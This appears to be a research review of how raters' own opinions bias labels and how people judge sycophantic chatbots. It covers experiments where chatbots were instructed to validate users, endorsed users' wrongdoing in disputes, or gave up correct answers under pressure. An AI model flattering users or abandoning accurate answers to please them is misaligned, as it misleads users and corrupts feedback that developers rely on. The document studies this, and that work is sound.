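Suppose a rater who favours stricter gun control knows what ten other people think about it, and four of them agree with her. Counting herself, 5 out of 11 people favour it, so she should estimate that 6/13, or 46%, of people do. An opponent who knew the same ten people's views would count 4 supporters out of 11, and should estimate 5/13, or 38%. The table shows how their estimates change if they give their own opinions more weight than one other person's.

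| How many people each rater counts herself as | Supporter's estimate of support | Opponent's estimate of support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/12 = 42% | 5/12 = 42% |
| One | 6/13 = 46% | 5/13 = 38% |
| Two | 7/14 = 50% | 5/14 = 36% |
| Ten | 15/22 = 68% | 5/22 = 23% |

If both raters count themselves once, their estimates differ by only about 8 points. If each counts herself as ten people, their estimates differ by 45 points, even though they have heard from the same people. If they counted themselves once and knew the views of 100 other people, their estimates should differ by about 1 point.

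The formula assumes the ten people are a random sample, but a rater's friends are not. A rater whose friends nearly all support gun control will overestimate support for it even if she counts herself only once. So a wrong estimate doesn't by itself show that someone gave her own opinion too much weight. To show that, researchers need to control what people know about others.

### How much weight people give themselves

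Krueger and Clement ran three experiments. In the first, 122 students at Brown University said whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality inventory, then estimated what percentage of adults would agree. The researchers told some students about false consensus beforehand and asked them to be as accurate as possible. They showed others the true percentage after each estimate, gave a third group both kinds of help, and gave the rest neither.

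For every one of the 40 statements, people who agreed with it gave a higher average estimate of how many people agree than those who disagreed. The gap averaged about 13 points among students who had no help and 9 points among those who had both kinds of help, but this difference was not statistically significant. Seeing the true percentages reduced the average error from about 22 points to about 19, mainly because students gave less extreme estimates, but they still leaned towards their own answers.

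The students also showed a fairly small bias on the paper's stricter test, with an average correlation of 0.16 between endorsing a statement and overestimating how many people agreed with it. Dawes was partly right, because the students' own answers contained useful information. The students' estimates correlated only weakly with the true percentages (0.07), and that correlation almost disappeared when the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers.

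However, students with unusual views relied on their own answers as much as students with typical views did, so they made larger errors. A company can't assume that a rater with rare opinions knows those opinions are rare.

The second experiment compared how much weight students gave their own answer with how much they gave someone else's. Each of 97 students said whether criticism or scolding hurt them terribly, and estimated how many people would say that it did. They then saw the answer of another student, supposedly picked at random, guessed what that student would estimate, and gave their own estimate again.

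The students expected the other person to show the false consensus effect. They guessed that someone who had agreed with the statement would estimate 66% agreement, and that someone who had disagreed would estimate 48%. But they made little use of the other person's answer in their own final estimates. A student's own answer changed the estimate by 21 points, while the other person's changed it by less than 10, which was not significant by the researchers' strict standard. Two conflicting answers should have roughly cancelled out, but students who agreed with the statement estimated 59% after seeing someone disagree, and students who disagreed estimated 47% after seeing someone agree.

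The students noticed the other person's answer and used it to predict that person's bias, but they considered it less informative about people in general than their own answer. This result counts against the idea that people simply fail to notice other people's opinions.

In the third experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated what percentage of Stanford students had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined meeting one participant by chance, then 3, then 20, all of whom had agreed. After imagining all 20, students who would have worn the sign themselves estimated that 67% had agreed, and those who would have refused estimated 52%. By Dawes's reasoning, both groups should have estimated more than 90%, and their estimates should have differed by less than 5 points instead of 15.

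Ordinary caution explains some of this. Another 97 students did the same task with chips from an urn and estimated only 84% after drawing 20 blue chips in a row, when the right answer was 95%. People may also have doubted that anyone would happen to meet 20 willing participants and no one who had refused. But neither explanation would account for why the gap between the two groups was nearly as wide after 20 answers as at the start.

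The false consensus effect seems to persist even when people have more reason to try hard than students in a study do. The social psychologist Brett Pelham points to research by Mullen on a television game show, where people showed the effect even though they stood to gain large rewards for accuracy. Paying raters a bonus for correctly guessing what users want might therefore not remove it either.

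All these experiments measured an association between people's own answers and their estimates, so people could be adopting a view because they think it is common, rather than the reverse. Krueger and Clement found only weak signs of that. Among students who first heard that 20 others had agreed to wear the sign, 43% said they would wear it too, compared with 31% of students who gave their own answer first, but the difference was not statistically significant. A rater who has no firm opinion about an answer may well be more easily influenced by what she thinks others would say.

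### Judging for "most users"

Telling raters to pick the answer that most users would find fair can keep their opinions out of the data, depending on how much weight they give those opinions when estimating what users think. It works for the two raters who know the same ten people if each counts their own opinion once. They then estimate support for gun control at 46% and 38%, so both conclude that most people oppose it. If we assume for simplicity that users find an answer fair when they agree with it, both raters pick the answer against gun control, including the one who supports it.

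If the supporter counts herself twice, her estimate is exactly 50% and she could pick either answer. With any more weight on her own view, she picks the answer she agrees with. In Krueger and Clement's second experiment, people gave their own answer slightly more than twice the weight of another person's. That question was about hurt feelings, though, and the tipping point would be different if the supporter knew more people or if their opinions were less evenly divided. But when opinion is close, the instruction can fail even if people aren't extremely self-centred.

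False consensus can also make the data harder to interpret. A developer can treat a rater's own opinion as one person's view, but if she gives the same label as her estimate of what most users want, the developer may treat it as information about thousands of people.

Raters who overestimate agreement may also fail to recognise that a question is disputed. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to mark a claim as contested if more than a third of users would reject it. A supporter of gun control who counts herself as ten people thinks that 32% of users disagree with her, so she doesn't mark the claim that stricter laws reduce deaths. An opponent who does the same thinks that only 23% disagree with her, so she doesn't mark the claim that stricter laws don't reduce deaths. Both raters treat the question as largely settled, even though they disagree about the answer.

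Most American raters know that people argue about guns. They may even think that they are outnumbered, as the supporters of affirmative action did in Sherman and colleagues' study. The greater danger is probably in things that only one side notices. A supporter may read "common-sense gun laws" as a plain description and fail to mark it as contested, because she doesn't realise that opponents would consider the phrase loaded.

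Hiring people who follow politics for a living might not help, even though they have better access to polls than most people. According to Zubrod and colleagues, Furnas and LaPira (2024) studied unelected political elites, such as lobbyists and journalists, and found that their perceptions of public opinion systematically reflected their own views.

### Predicting how another group would rate

A researcher can also ask raters to predict the labels of a particular group rather than those of users in general. Weerasooriya and colleagues did this in a 2023 paper on what they called "vicarious offense". They asked annotators with different political leanings whether they found political comments from the internet offensive, and whether they thought people with other leanings would. The annotators were poor at predicting the other groups' reactions, and so were the language models the researchers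 tested.

Asking raters to predict the views of a named group might at least stop them from assuming that everyone resembles them. Krueger and Clement mention an earlier study in which people projected too much onto the general population and their own gender, but not onto the other gender. If politics works the same way, a Democrat who predicts what Republicans will find offensive may not rely much on her own reaction. She could still be wrong, perhaps because she relies on a stereotype, so her prediction can't replace asking Republicans. Some scoring methods, however, can use raters' predictions even when they are inaccurate.

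The models in that paper are now several generations old, so its results for models are weak evidence about current ones. Its results for people should become outdated more slowly.

### When a language model does the rating

Developers now often use language models in place of human raters because models are cheaper and faster. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2025) found that popular language models also show the false consensus effect, even though a model has no like-minded friends and no self-esteem to protect. In a second study, they varied the style of the prompt and identified conditions that made the effect stronger or weaker than in normal use.

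The false consensus effect in models is best understood as a pattern in their answers, in which a model that gives a certain answer also tends to estimate that more people would give it. A model doesn't necessarily have a settled opinion as a person does, and it may take a different position if someone rewords the question. The cause may also be quite different from the causes in people. For instance, a model may tend to stay consistent with what it has already written, so after taking a position it is more likely to describe that position as popular. Or some opinions may be more common in its training data than among the public.

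Choi and colleagues studied the models' estimates of other people's views, so applying their findings to preference labels is an inference. If that inference holds, a model could in some ways be a worse rater than a biased person, because a developer who uses a single model for every comparison has nothing to offset its mistakes. Human raters' mistakes about what most people think may partly cancel out if the raters come from both sides of an issue, though not if nearly all of them are on one side.

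Models are easier to test than human raters, who would get tired long before they had answered enough questions. A developer can ask a model to estimate public opinion on thousands of questions for which good polls exist, and see whether its estimates change when it first argues for one side. Since the effect varies with the prompt, the developer can also try different instructions before collecting any labels.

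## Whether agreeing chatbots are seen as neutral

The rater in the gun-control example rated the answer she agreed with as more neutral, although both answers were equally slanted. Several recent experiments have put real people in roughly her position, usually by having them talk to a chatbot that took their side or opposed them. People often didn't notice or didn't mind when a chatbot sided with them, but they were better at spotting a slant in answers to other people's questions.

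### Chatbots that took sides on politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, report three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes how each one worked. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and the researchers divided them into four groups:

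- One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had instructions to validate and affirm their views.
- Another discussed it with a chatbot that had instructions to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives.
- A third discussed it with GPT-4o without any special instructions.
- A control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how sure they were of their view, before and after the conversation.

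The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 people and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It left out the chatbot without instructions and split the agreeing and challenging chatbots into versions that gave facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. The researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans fairly even throughout.

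People saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. They also preferred the agreeing chatbots and tended to choose them.

One kind of chatbot had instructions to argue for the participant's existing view, and the other to argue against it. A supporter of gun control with the agreeing chatbot and an opponent with the challenging one should therefore both have heard arguments for gun control. Typically, the supporter thought the chatbot was unbiased and the opponent thought it was highly biased. In the hostile media effect, partisans see bias in balanced coverage, whereas participants with the agreeing chatbot overlooked a slant in their favour.

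Part of the explanation may be that people can't see a chatbot's instructions from a single conversation. A supporter of gun control would get much the same replies from a chatbot that agrees with everyone as from one that always supports gun control. She would have to watch it talk to an opponent to know which it was. But she also couldn't tell whether a challenging chatbot was following instructions to disagree with her or took the same position with everyone. If missing information were the whole explanation, people should have been about equally unsure of both chatbots.

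Naive realism would explain why participants saw the challenging chatbot as more biased than the agreeing one. The rational account might explain it too, if people who doubted a chatbot's reliability also called it biased. Some participants may also have been reacting to how the challenging chatbot behaved, since anyone who disputes everything you say for a whole conversation may seem to have an agenda.

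The conversations also changed people's opinions slightly. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher. The challenging chatbot, which people considered highly biased, still made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme on average than in the control group. This resembles Guess and Coppock's finding that people criticise unwelcome evidence but still move towards it.

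The chatbot without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. The findings about agreeing chatbots therefore come from models the researchers had made agreeable, and ordinary chatbots may agree less on politics.

### Facts and validation

The third experiment tested which features of an agreeing chatbot affected people. Those who talked to the agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the challenging one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme and certain, and that validation made the conversations more enjoyable.

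One-sided facts are harder to notice than praise. Suppose a chatbot tells the gun-control supporter about four real studies that found fewer deaths under stricter laws, and leaves out four that found no effect. It hasn't said anything false or flattered her. She would need to know about the missing studies to see the slant, and people usually ask a chatbot about a subject because they don't know the research. A rater who checked each claim would find them all correct, and might reasonably give the answer full marks for accuracy.

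Rathje and colleagues also found that agreeing chatbots inflated people's belief that they were better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. If the same happens with objectivity, an agreeing chatbot would make people more confident that their own views are objective, and so more likely to see the chatbot as unbiased.

Hedrih notes that the work was still a preprint in January 2026, so it had not yet gone through peer review.

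### Advice about personal conflicts

People tend to have already made up their minds when they argue about guns, but they may be less sure of themselves when they ask for advice about a quarrel with a friend. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

They first measured how often 11 language models endorse what users have done or plan to do. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 points more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the author of every one of these posts, but the models sided with the author in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful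 acts, including forging a supervisor's signature. (The article summarises the gap as models affirming users "49% more often than humans". This seems to mean percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero.)

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how people respond. In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. Study 2a also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, while study 2b varied whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI.

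The 800 people in study 3 each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Half used a version instructed to treat their actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other half used a version instructed to treat their actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

The table shows how many points the sycophantic replies changed people's answers on a seven-point scale (0 to 7 for the trust scales). Performance trust is belief that the adviser is capable, and moral trust is belief that it has integrity.

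| Effect of a sycophantic reply on | Study 2a (imagined dispute) | Study 2b (imagined, source varied) | Study 3 (own conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

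People rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In studies 2a and 3, they also trusted the sycophantic adviser 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The effects on people's view of the dispute were mostly larger than these. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

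When people were told that a reply came from an AI, they rated its quality 0.64 points lower than when they thought a person had written it, and their moral trust was 1.09 points lower, but the reply influenced their view of the dispute just as much. A warm tone didn't change that influence either.

The comparison makes the sycophantic replies look somewhat better than they should. In study 3, the non-sycophantic chatbot had instructions to disapprove of whatever people had done. Some of the 800 participants must have behaved reasonably in their real conflicts, and they were right to think badly of a chatbot that insisted otherwise. Studies 2a and 2b are a fairer test because the forum supported the unwelcome verdict. People still preferred the flattering verdict in those studies, though they were only imagining that the dispute was theirs.

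### Calling a chatbot objective

In study 2b, Cheng and colleagues also asked people how objective they thought the adviser was. For each additional point of perceived objectivity, a sycophantic reply increased people's sense of being in the right by a further 0.72 points and reduced their willingness to make amends by a further 0.52 points. A sycophantic chatbot therefore probably does the most harm to people who see it as impartial.

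The researchers randomly assigned the replies but not people's opinions of the adviser, so cause and effect are uncertain. People presumably rated the adviser's objectivity after reading its reply, and someone the reply had convinced might call the adviser objective for that reason.

The article adds that participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In an earlier preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say that people mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to the non-sycophantic chatbot. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports the same thing. In this study, agreement made the chatbot seem neither more nor less objective.

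Cheng and colleagues' result is weaker than Rathje and colleagues' and in one way contradicts it. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the chatbot that opposed them as highly biased, while Cheng and colleagues' participants called the opposing chatbot objective as often as the flattering one. The difference could come from the measure, since counting how often people happen to mention objectivity is much cruder than asking everyone to rate bias and could easily miss a real gap. It could also come from the subject. Study 3 used disputes that the researchers had chosen to be ambiguous, and a person who already half suspects that she behaved badly may accept criticism as fair, whereas few people have similar doubts about their position on abortion.

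The wording of the replies probably makes sycophancy harder to notice. According to Stanford, the models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language instead. One user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to be unemployed for two years while dating a girlfriend. The model took the user's side in neutral language, replying that this behaviour, "while unconventional," seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

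People may also mistake a neutral reply for agreement. Cheng and colleagues left a neutral chatbot out of their experiments, partly because they found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. If you ask how to tell your sister that she isn't invited to your wedding, and a chatbot drafts the message without comment, you may assume the plan is fine.

The researchers had a similar problem when they sorted the models' replies. GPT-4o's labels matched human annotators' labels well for replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected an action, but didn't reliably match them on which of the remaining replies were implicit endorsements and which were neutral. The researchers therefore left both kinds out of their main results. A developer who asks raters to score neutrality needs them to make roughly this distinction between implicit endorsement and neutrality.

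*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a design that could help answer this question. It compares an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without taking a side, and two of its studies also include a challenging chatbot. The paper argues that agreement and challenge may each have an effect, so researchers who compare only those two can't tell whether people are favoring the chatbot that agrees or reacting against the one that doesn't.

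### Democrats who saw a slant to the left

The best evidence that people can see a slant towards their own side comes from a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, described in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). They put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and asked Americans to judge the slant of the answers. The 10,007 participants compared answers in pairs, making 180,126 assessments.

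On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought that nearly all the models' answers leaned left, and this was true of Democrats as well as Republicans. Republicans saw a stronger slant, and saw one in the models of all eight companies. Democrats saw one in the models of seven. (On average, people rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and couldn't distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's from neutral. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so these rankings tell us little about current ones.)

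Democrats saw a slant in answers that leaned their way, so they weren't simply taking their own position as neutral, but they may have done so to some extent. Suppose answers and readers are placed on a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), and a reader at −5 judges one answer at −5 and another at 5. If she judges slant from the true centre, both answers look 5 points from neutral. If she judges it from her own position, the first looks neutral and the second looks 10 points from neutral. She could also judge from somewhere in between.

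| Where the reader places neutral | Apparent slant of the answer on her side | Apparent slant of the answer on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| The true centre (0) | 5 | 5 |
| 30% of the way to her own view (−1.5) | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Her own view (−5) | 0 | 10 |

Westwood and colleagues' results look like the middle row. Both parties saw the slant, but the party it favoured saw less of it. Rathje and colleagues' results look more like the bottom row, since people saw the chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and the one that challenged them as highly biased.

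Several differences between the studies could explain this. Westwood and colleagues' participants compared two answers to somebody else's questions, and they were asked something different about them. A Democrat can say that an answer leans left and still think it is correct, because "left-leaning" describes a position, but she may not want to call an answer she considers true "biased", because that is an accusation. Sherman and colleagues described naive realists making the same distinction about their own politics.

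The choice of topics probably helped too. Most of the questions were about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty, and it is easier to admit a political side to a value judgement than to something you regard as fact. Hall and his co-authors plan to test questions with clear factual answers. Hall suspects that people may see bias in an answer that only states the facts.

Westwood and colleagues also had people rate answers from models instructed to take a neutral stance. One Google model's answer on the death penalty, for example, included strong arguments from both sides and a statement that there was no widespread consensus. People found the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality, and trusted them more. Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. So many people prefer a balanced answer to a slanted one when they have the choice. Rathje and colleagues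 found that people prefer agreement, but they compared it with opposition, which is much less attractive than balance.

### Reading someone else's conversation

People who read a stranger's conversation with a chatbot can easily tell whether the chatbot is siding with the user. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for measuring this. In its second study, 291 people each read one conversation between a user and a chatbot. Some chatbots had been told to agree and flatter, and others to challenge the user's view. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers rated the sycophancy of the agreeing chatbots at 4.09 and that of the challenging ones at 2.70.

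On average, readers rated agreeing conversations as more sycophantic than challenging ones by 2.32 times the typical spread of the ratings (*d* = 2.32). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of an agreeing conversation would give a higher sycophancy score than a randomly chosen reader of a challenging one about 95% of the time. In a third study, with 295 new people and different conversations, the difference was smaller but still very large (*d* = 1.57). Three language models rated 838 such conversations and separated the two kinds more sharply than people did.

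None of these people were rating their own conversations. The chatbot agreed with A, a stranger whom the reader might well have thought was wrong. The questionnaire also asked mostly about plain behaviour, such as whether the chatbot supported A's viewpoint or questioned A's assumptions. Someone can answer those questions correctly and still consider the chatbot fair. So the study shows that outsiders can easily see agreement, but people may still overlook it when a chatbot agrees with them.

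The questionnaire has three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. The table shows how each part correlated with readers' trust in the chatbot and their rating of its information, with the second study's figure first and then the third's.

| What readers saw in the chatbot | Correlation with trust | Correlation with quality of information |
|---|---|---|
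| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 |
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 |

Rehani and colleagues' readers, who judged other people's conversations, apparently trusted a chatbot less when it grovelled, but its uncritical agreement with the user made no difference to them. Cheng and colleagues' participants, by contrast, gave higher ratings for quality and trust to replies that took their side. A paid annotator reading a stranger's conversation is much like Rehani and colleagues' readers, while a user who clicks a thumbs-up is like the people in study 3, so the user's rating is probably more distorted. However, the annotator may be less detached when the stranger shares her opinion, and Rehani and colleagues did not match the conversations to their readers' views.

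In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problem-solving tasks with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, without any hint about whether the two differed. The vast majority couldn't tell their styles of response apart. They attributed differences in the replies to the task or to how they had phrased their requests. They did notice some of the consequences, and said the less sycophantic chatbot gave them more alternative ideas and improved their work more.

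Yet when the researchers asked about chatbots in everyday life, a dozen participants described them contradicting themselves to keep agreeing with the user. Dan Jurafsky, senior author on the paper by Cheng and colleagues, likewise told Stanford that users know models flatter people but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. This lack of awareness is much like the bias blind spot.

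### When agreement passes for neutrality

People seem most likely to mistake a chatbot's agreement for neutrality when they are discussing their own opinions or behaviour, the chatbot sounds measured, and they have no balanced answer to compare it with. An ordinary conversation with an assistant usually meets all three conditions. People seem least likely to make this mistake when they are judging answers to a stranger's question and researchers ask them which way each answer leans. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say which matters most.

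A developer that asks users whether its assistant is biased could get badly misleading results. Suppose one assistant gives everyone the same balanced answer about guns, and another agrees with whoever is asking. Partisans on both sides may find the first slightly hostile and the second perfectly fair. Both Democrats and Republicans would then rate the second as more neutral, even though it tells them opposite things. Westwood and colleagues avoided this problem by having everyone judge answers to the same questions.

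None of these studies measured naive realism as a trait of the raters. Rathje and colleagues asked how certain people were of their attitudes, which is different, because a person can be certain of a view and still admit that it reflects her upbringing. Cheng and colleagues asked people how objective the adviser was, but not how objective they considered themselves.

A researcher could repeat Rathje and colleagues' first experiment and have people fill in the bias blind spot scale beforehand. If naive realism causes the gap between people's bias ratings of the agreeing and the challenging chatbot, the gap should be largest among high scorers. If it is just as large among low scorers, something else probably causes it, perhaps just that people dislike being contradicted.

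## Whether agreeing answers are scored as more accurate and helpful

People can think a chatbot is fair and still rate it as inaccurate or unhelpful, so accuracy and helpfulness need separate evidence. Tasks with known right answers are a good place to start because the influence of raters' opinions shows up as errors. Companies have long paid crowd workers, who do small tasks online, to label text, and some researchers have compared these labels with the workers' opinions.

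### Opinions that show up in labels

In *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, 2019), crowd workers labelled statements on controversial topics as neutral or opinionated. In a shorter paper, *LimitBias!*, the researchers had proposed measuring bias by comparing each worker's opinion on a topic with the worker's labels for statements about it. Workers with strong opinions produced biased labels, even when they had experience with this kind of work.

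This task comes close to testing the first tenet of naive realism. A worker judges only whether a statement expresses an opinion, not whether it is true. If a gun-control supporter labels "weak gun laws cost lives" as neutral and "gun laws punish the law-abiding" as opinionated, she has apparently mistaken her own side's opinion for a plain description. But she could also be skewing the data on purpose.

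Workers can also disagree because items or instructions are ambiguous. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) cites Aroyo and colleagues, who distinguish this from disagreement that comes from people's different views of a subject. Ambiguity alone wouldn't make the labels match the workers' opinions, but it does make it easier for those opinions to affect the labels.

Fact-checking tests accuracy scores more directly. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) first reanalysed labels that 200 American crowd workers had given to 180 political statements. Experts had already rated the statements, 120 for the American site PolitiFact and 60 for the Australian broadcaster ABC. Before they started, the workers reported their general political view, their preferred party, and their opinions on the US southern border and environmental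 regulation. Each then judged 11 statements, including two used only to catch careless work.

Draws and colleagues converted all the ratings to three levels (−1 for false, 0 for in between and 1 for true) and subtracted the experts' rating from the worker's. The average error was +0.32, so workers rated the statements about a third of a level truer than the experts did. Republicans and very conservative workers overrated them most. There was also a slight trend for workers, especially Republicans, to be more generous to statements that confirmed their political views.

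Workers were already too generous, so this extra generosity towards their own party made the average worker less accurate about its statements than about other parties'. If workers had been too sceptical, the same bias could have made them more accurate about their own party. Suppose two workers both add 0.1 to their ratings of statements from their own side, but one otherwise rates everything 0.3 too high and the other rates everything 0.3 too low. The generous worker's errors are 0.4 for her own side and 0.3 for the other. The sceptical worker's are −0.2 and −0.3, so she is more accurate about her own side. A developer who checks only how often raters are right could therefore miss the bias, or even mistake it for skill.

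Draws and colleagues used these patterns to form hypotheses, then collected new labels to test them. Workers again overrated the truth of statements in general. Their labels also varied with their belief in science and showed signs of overconfidence and the affect heuristic, here meaning that they judged a statement truer if they liked the person who made it. An AI answer has no politician's name on it, but a user may come to like the assistant and could then rate its answers as more accurate.

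The slight trend in the older data is much weaker than the death-penalty experiments would suggest. A third of the statements were about Australian politics, where American workers probably had no side to take, and a hostile reader has less to find fault with in a single sentence than in a description of a study. However, according to Draws and colleagues, an earlier study by La Barbera and colleagues found that workers' political background was the main bias affecting how well they judged misinformation.

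### The accurate assistant that people liked less

None of those workers were rating an AI assistant. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, which they called personas:

- The objective persona had instructions to judge claims on their merits, push back on mistakes and keep its position unless the user gave a genuine reason to change it.
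- The default persona had no special instructions.
- The mildly sycophantic persona had instructions to lead with agreement and raise any concerns gently.
- The strongly sycophantic persona had instructions to agree even when it had doubts, and never to say that the user was wrong.

Naveed and Fain first ran the personas through published tests. In one, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the persona's answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and argued for a different answer. Another used pairs of stories that described the same quarrel from opposite sides to measure how often a persona told both people they were not at fault.

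| Test | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after pressure from the user | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Correct answers to general questions, without pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Quarrels in which it cleared both sides | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

The instructions hardly changed how well the model answered ordinary questions. They changed how often it gave up a right answer when someone objected.

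Next, 200 Americans each discussed three topics with one of the personas: whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day working week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They then rated the conversation on five-point scales. The objective persona averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. The default persona scored higher than the objective one on satisfaction (4.41 against 3.76) and trust (4.26 against 3.73). After adjustment for topic and initial views, the objective persona scored 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than each of the others on respect and about 0.5 to 0.6 lower on satisfaction. On trust, it differed significantly only from the default, which scored 0.5 points higher.

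The study didn't test whether people prefer a chatbot that gets things wrong. Its accuracy figures come from TruthfulQA, while its ratings come from conversations about policies on which reasonable people disagree. Participants never saw the strongly sycophantic persona abandon a correct answer, so they can't have approved of that. Naveed and Fain point out that testing this preference would require measuring accuracy and approval in the same conversation.

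The objective persona also had instructions to skip unnecessary praise, be brief and admit uncertainty, while the mildly sycophantic one had instructions to be warm and avoid expressing doubt. People who rated the objective persona as less respectful may simply have been describing its tone correctly. Its admissions of uncertainty may also have made people trust it less. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023) that people noticed fewer factual errors in answers with assertive wording. The models they used are now very old, but readers probably still trust confident prose. There is little reason to hedge in an answer that agrees with everything a user says, so part of its accuracy rating may come from its style.

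The two sycophantic personas also weren't rated significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. If people rewarded agreement in proportion to how much they got, the strongly sycophantic persona should have scored clearly higher. Perhaps the default already agreed with users enough to get most of the possible increase in ratings. Its answers matched users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three tests where an impartial model would score about 50%, and ratings above 4 out of 5 leave little room for improvement. There were also only about 50 people per persona, too few to detect a small difference.

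People came away less confident of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% of discussions with the default. They changed their opinion about equally often with all four personas, in roughly 37% of discussions. Someone who leaves a discussion less confident might reasonably call it unsatisfying, even if her confidence is now closer to what the evidence supports.

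Naveed and Fain also ran a second study, which measured whether the feedback improved people's writing. Another 198 people drafted two emails, a complaint about a wrong delivery and a request for action on noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the personas. A language model that didn't know which persona had given the feedback graded the drafts from 0 to 5. The drafts improved by about 0.3 points on average, and their final quality did not differ significantly between personas. People with the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with about 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but the extra words had no detectable benefit. So on an easy task, a user who prefers the friendlier assistant may not lose anything by using it.

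### When agreement ruins the work

Agreement should do more harm when the user's ideas are wrong and the task is hard. *Invisible Saboteurs*, the study in which most novices failed to notice a chatbot's sycophancy, tested this with 24 undergraduates who knew some machine learning. Each student tried to repair two models, with help from a highly sycophantic chatbot on one and a less sycophantic chatbot on the other. The researchers planted four errors in each model and asked the students to write down what they thought was wrong before they started, so the chatbots had some mistaken ideas to agree with or correct.

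The researchers scored each repair as a percentage of the improvement that fixing all four errors would bring. Students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the highly sycophantic one, and the 5% was not statistically distinguishable from no improvement. Yet the students did not rate either chatbot as significantly more helpful, reliable or enjoyable than the other.

The students credited the less sycophantic chatbot with more improvement and more alternative ideas, but they didn't judge it more helpful or reliable. When the researchers asked what differences they had noticed, 12 of the 24 said none and another 5 mentioned things like formatting or depth of explanation. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest difference in the ratings. But a fair score should have favoured the less sycophantic chatbot by a wide margin, so equal scores suggest that the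 students overrated the more sycophantic one.

One student's rating shows how this can happen. The student believed that a model couldn't be overfitting (memorising its training examples instead of learning a general pattern) because it used only six features of the data. Overfitting was one of the errors the researchers had planted, and the less sycophantic chatbot pointed it out. The student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low score for reliability, still convinced that overfitting wasn't the problem. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe this reasoning, in which a source that contradicts a firm belief looks unreliable, and it failed here because the student's belief was wrong.

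Agreement can mislead in the opposite direction. Another student, who had relied too heavily on the sycophantic chatbot's advice, expected a chatbot to correct any mistakes. If the chatbot doesn't correct her, a rater with that expectation will take this as a sign that she was right, and so has good reason to score the answer as accurate.

### Agreement that people see through

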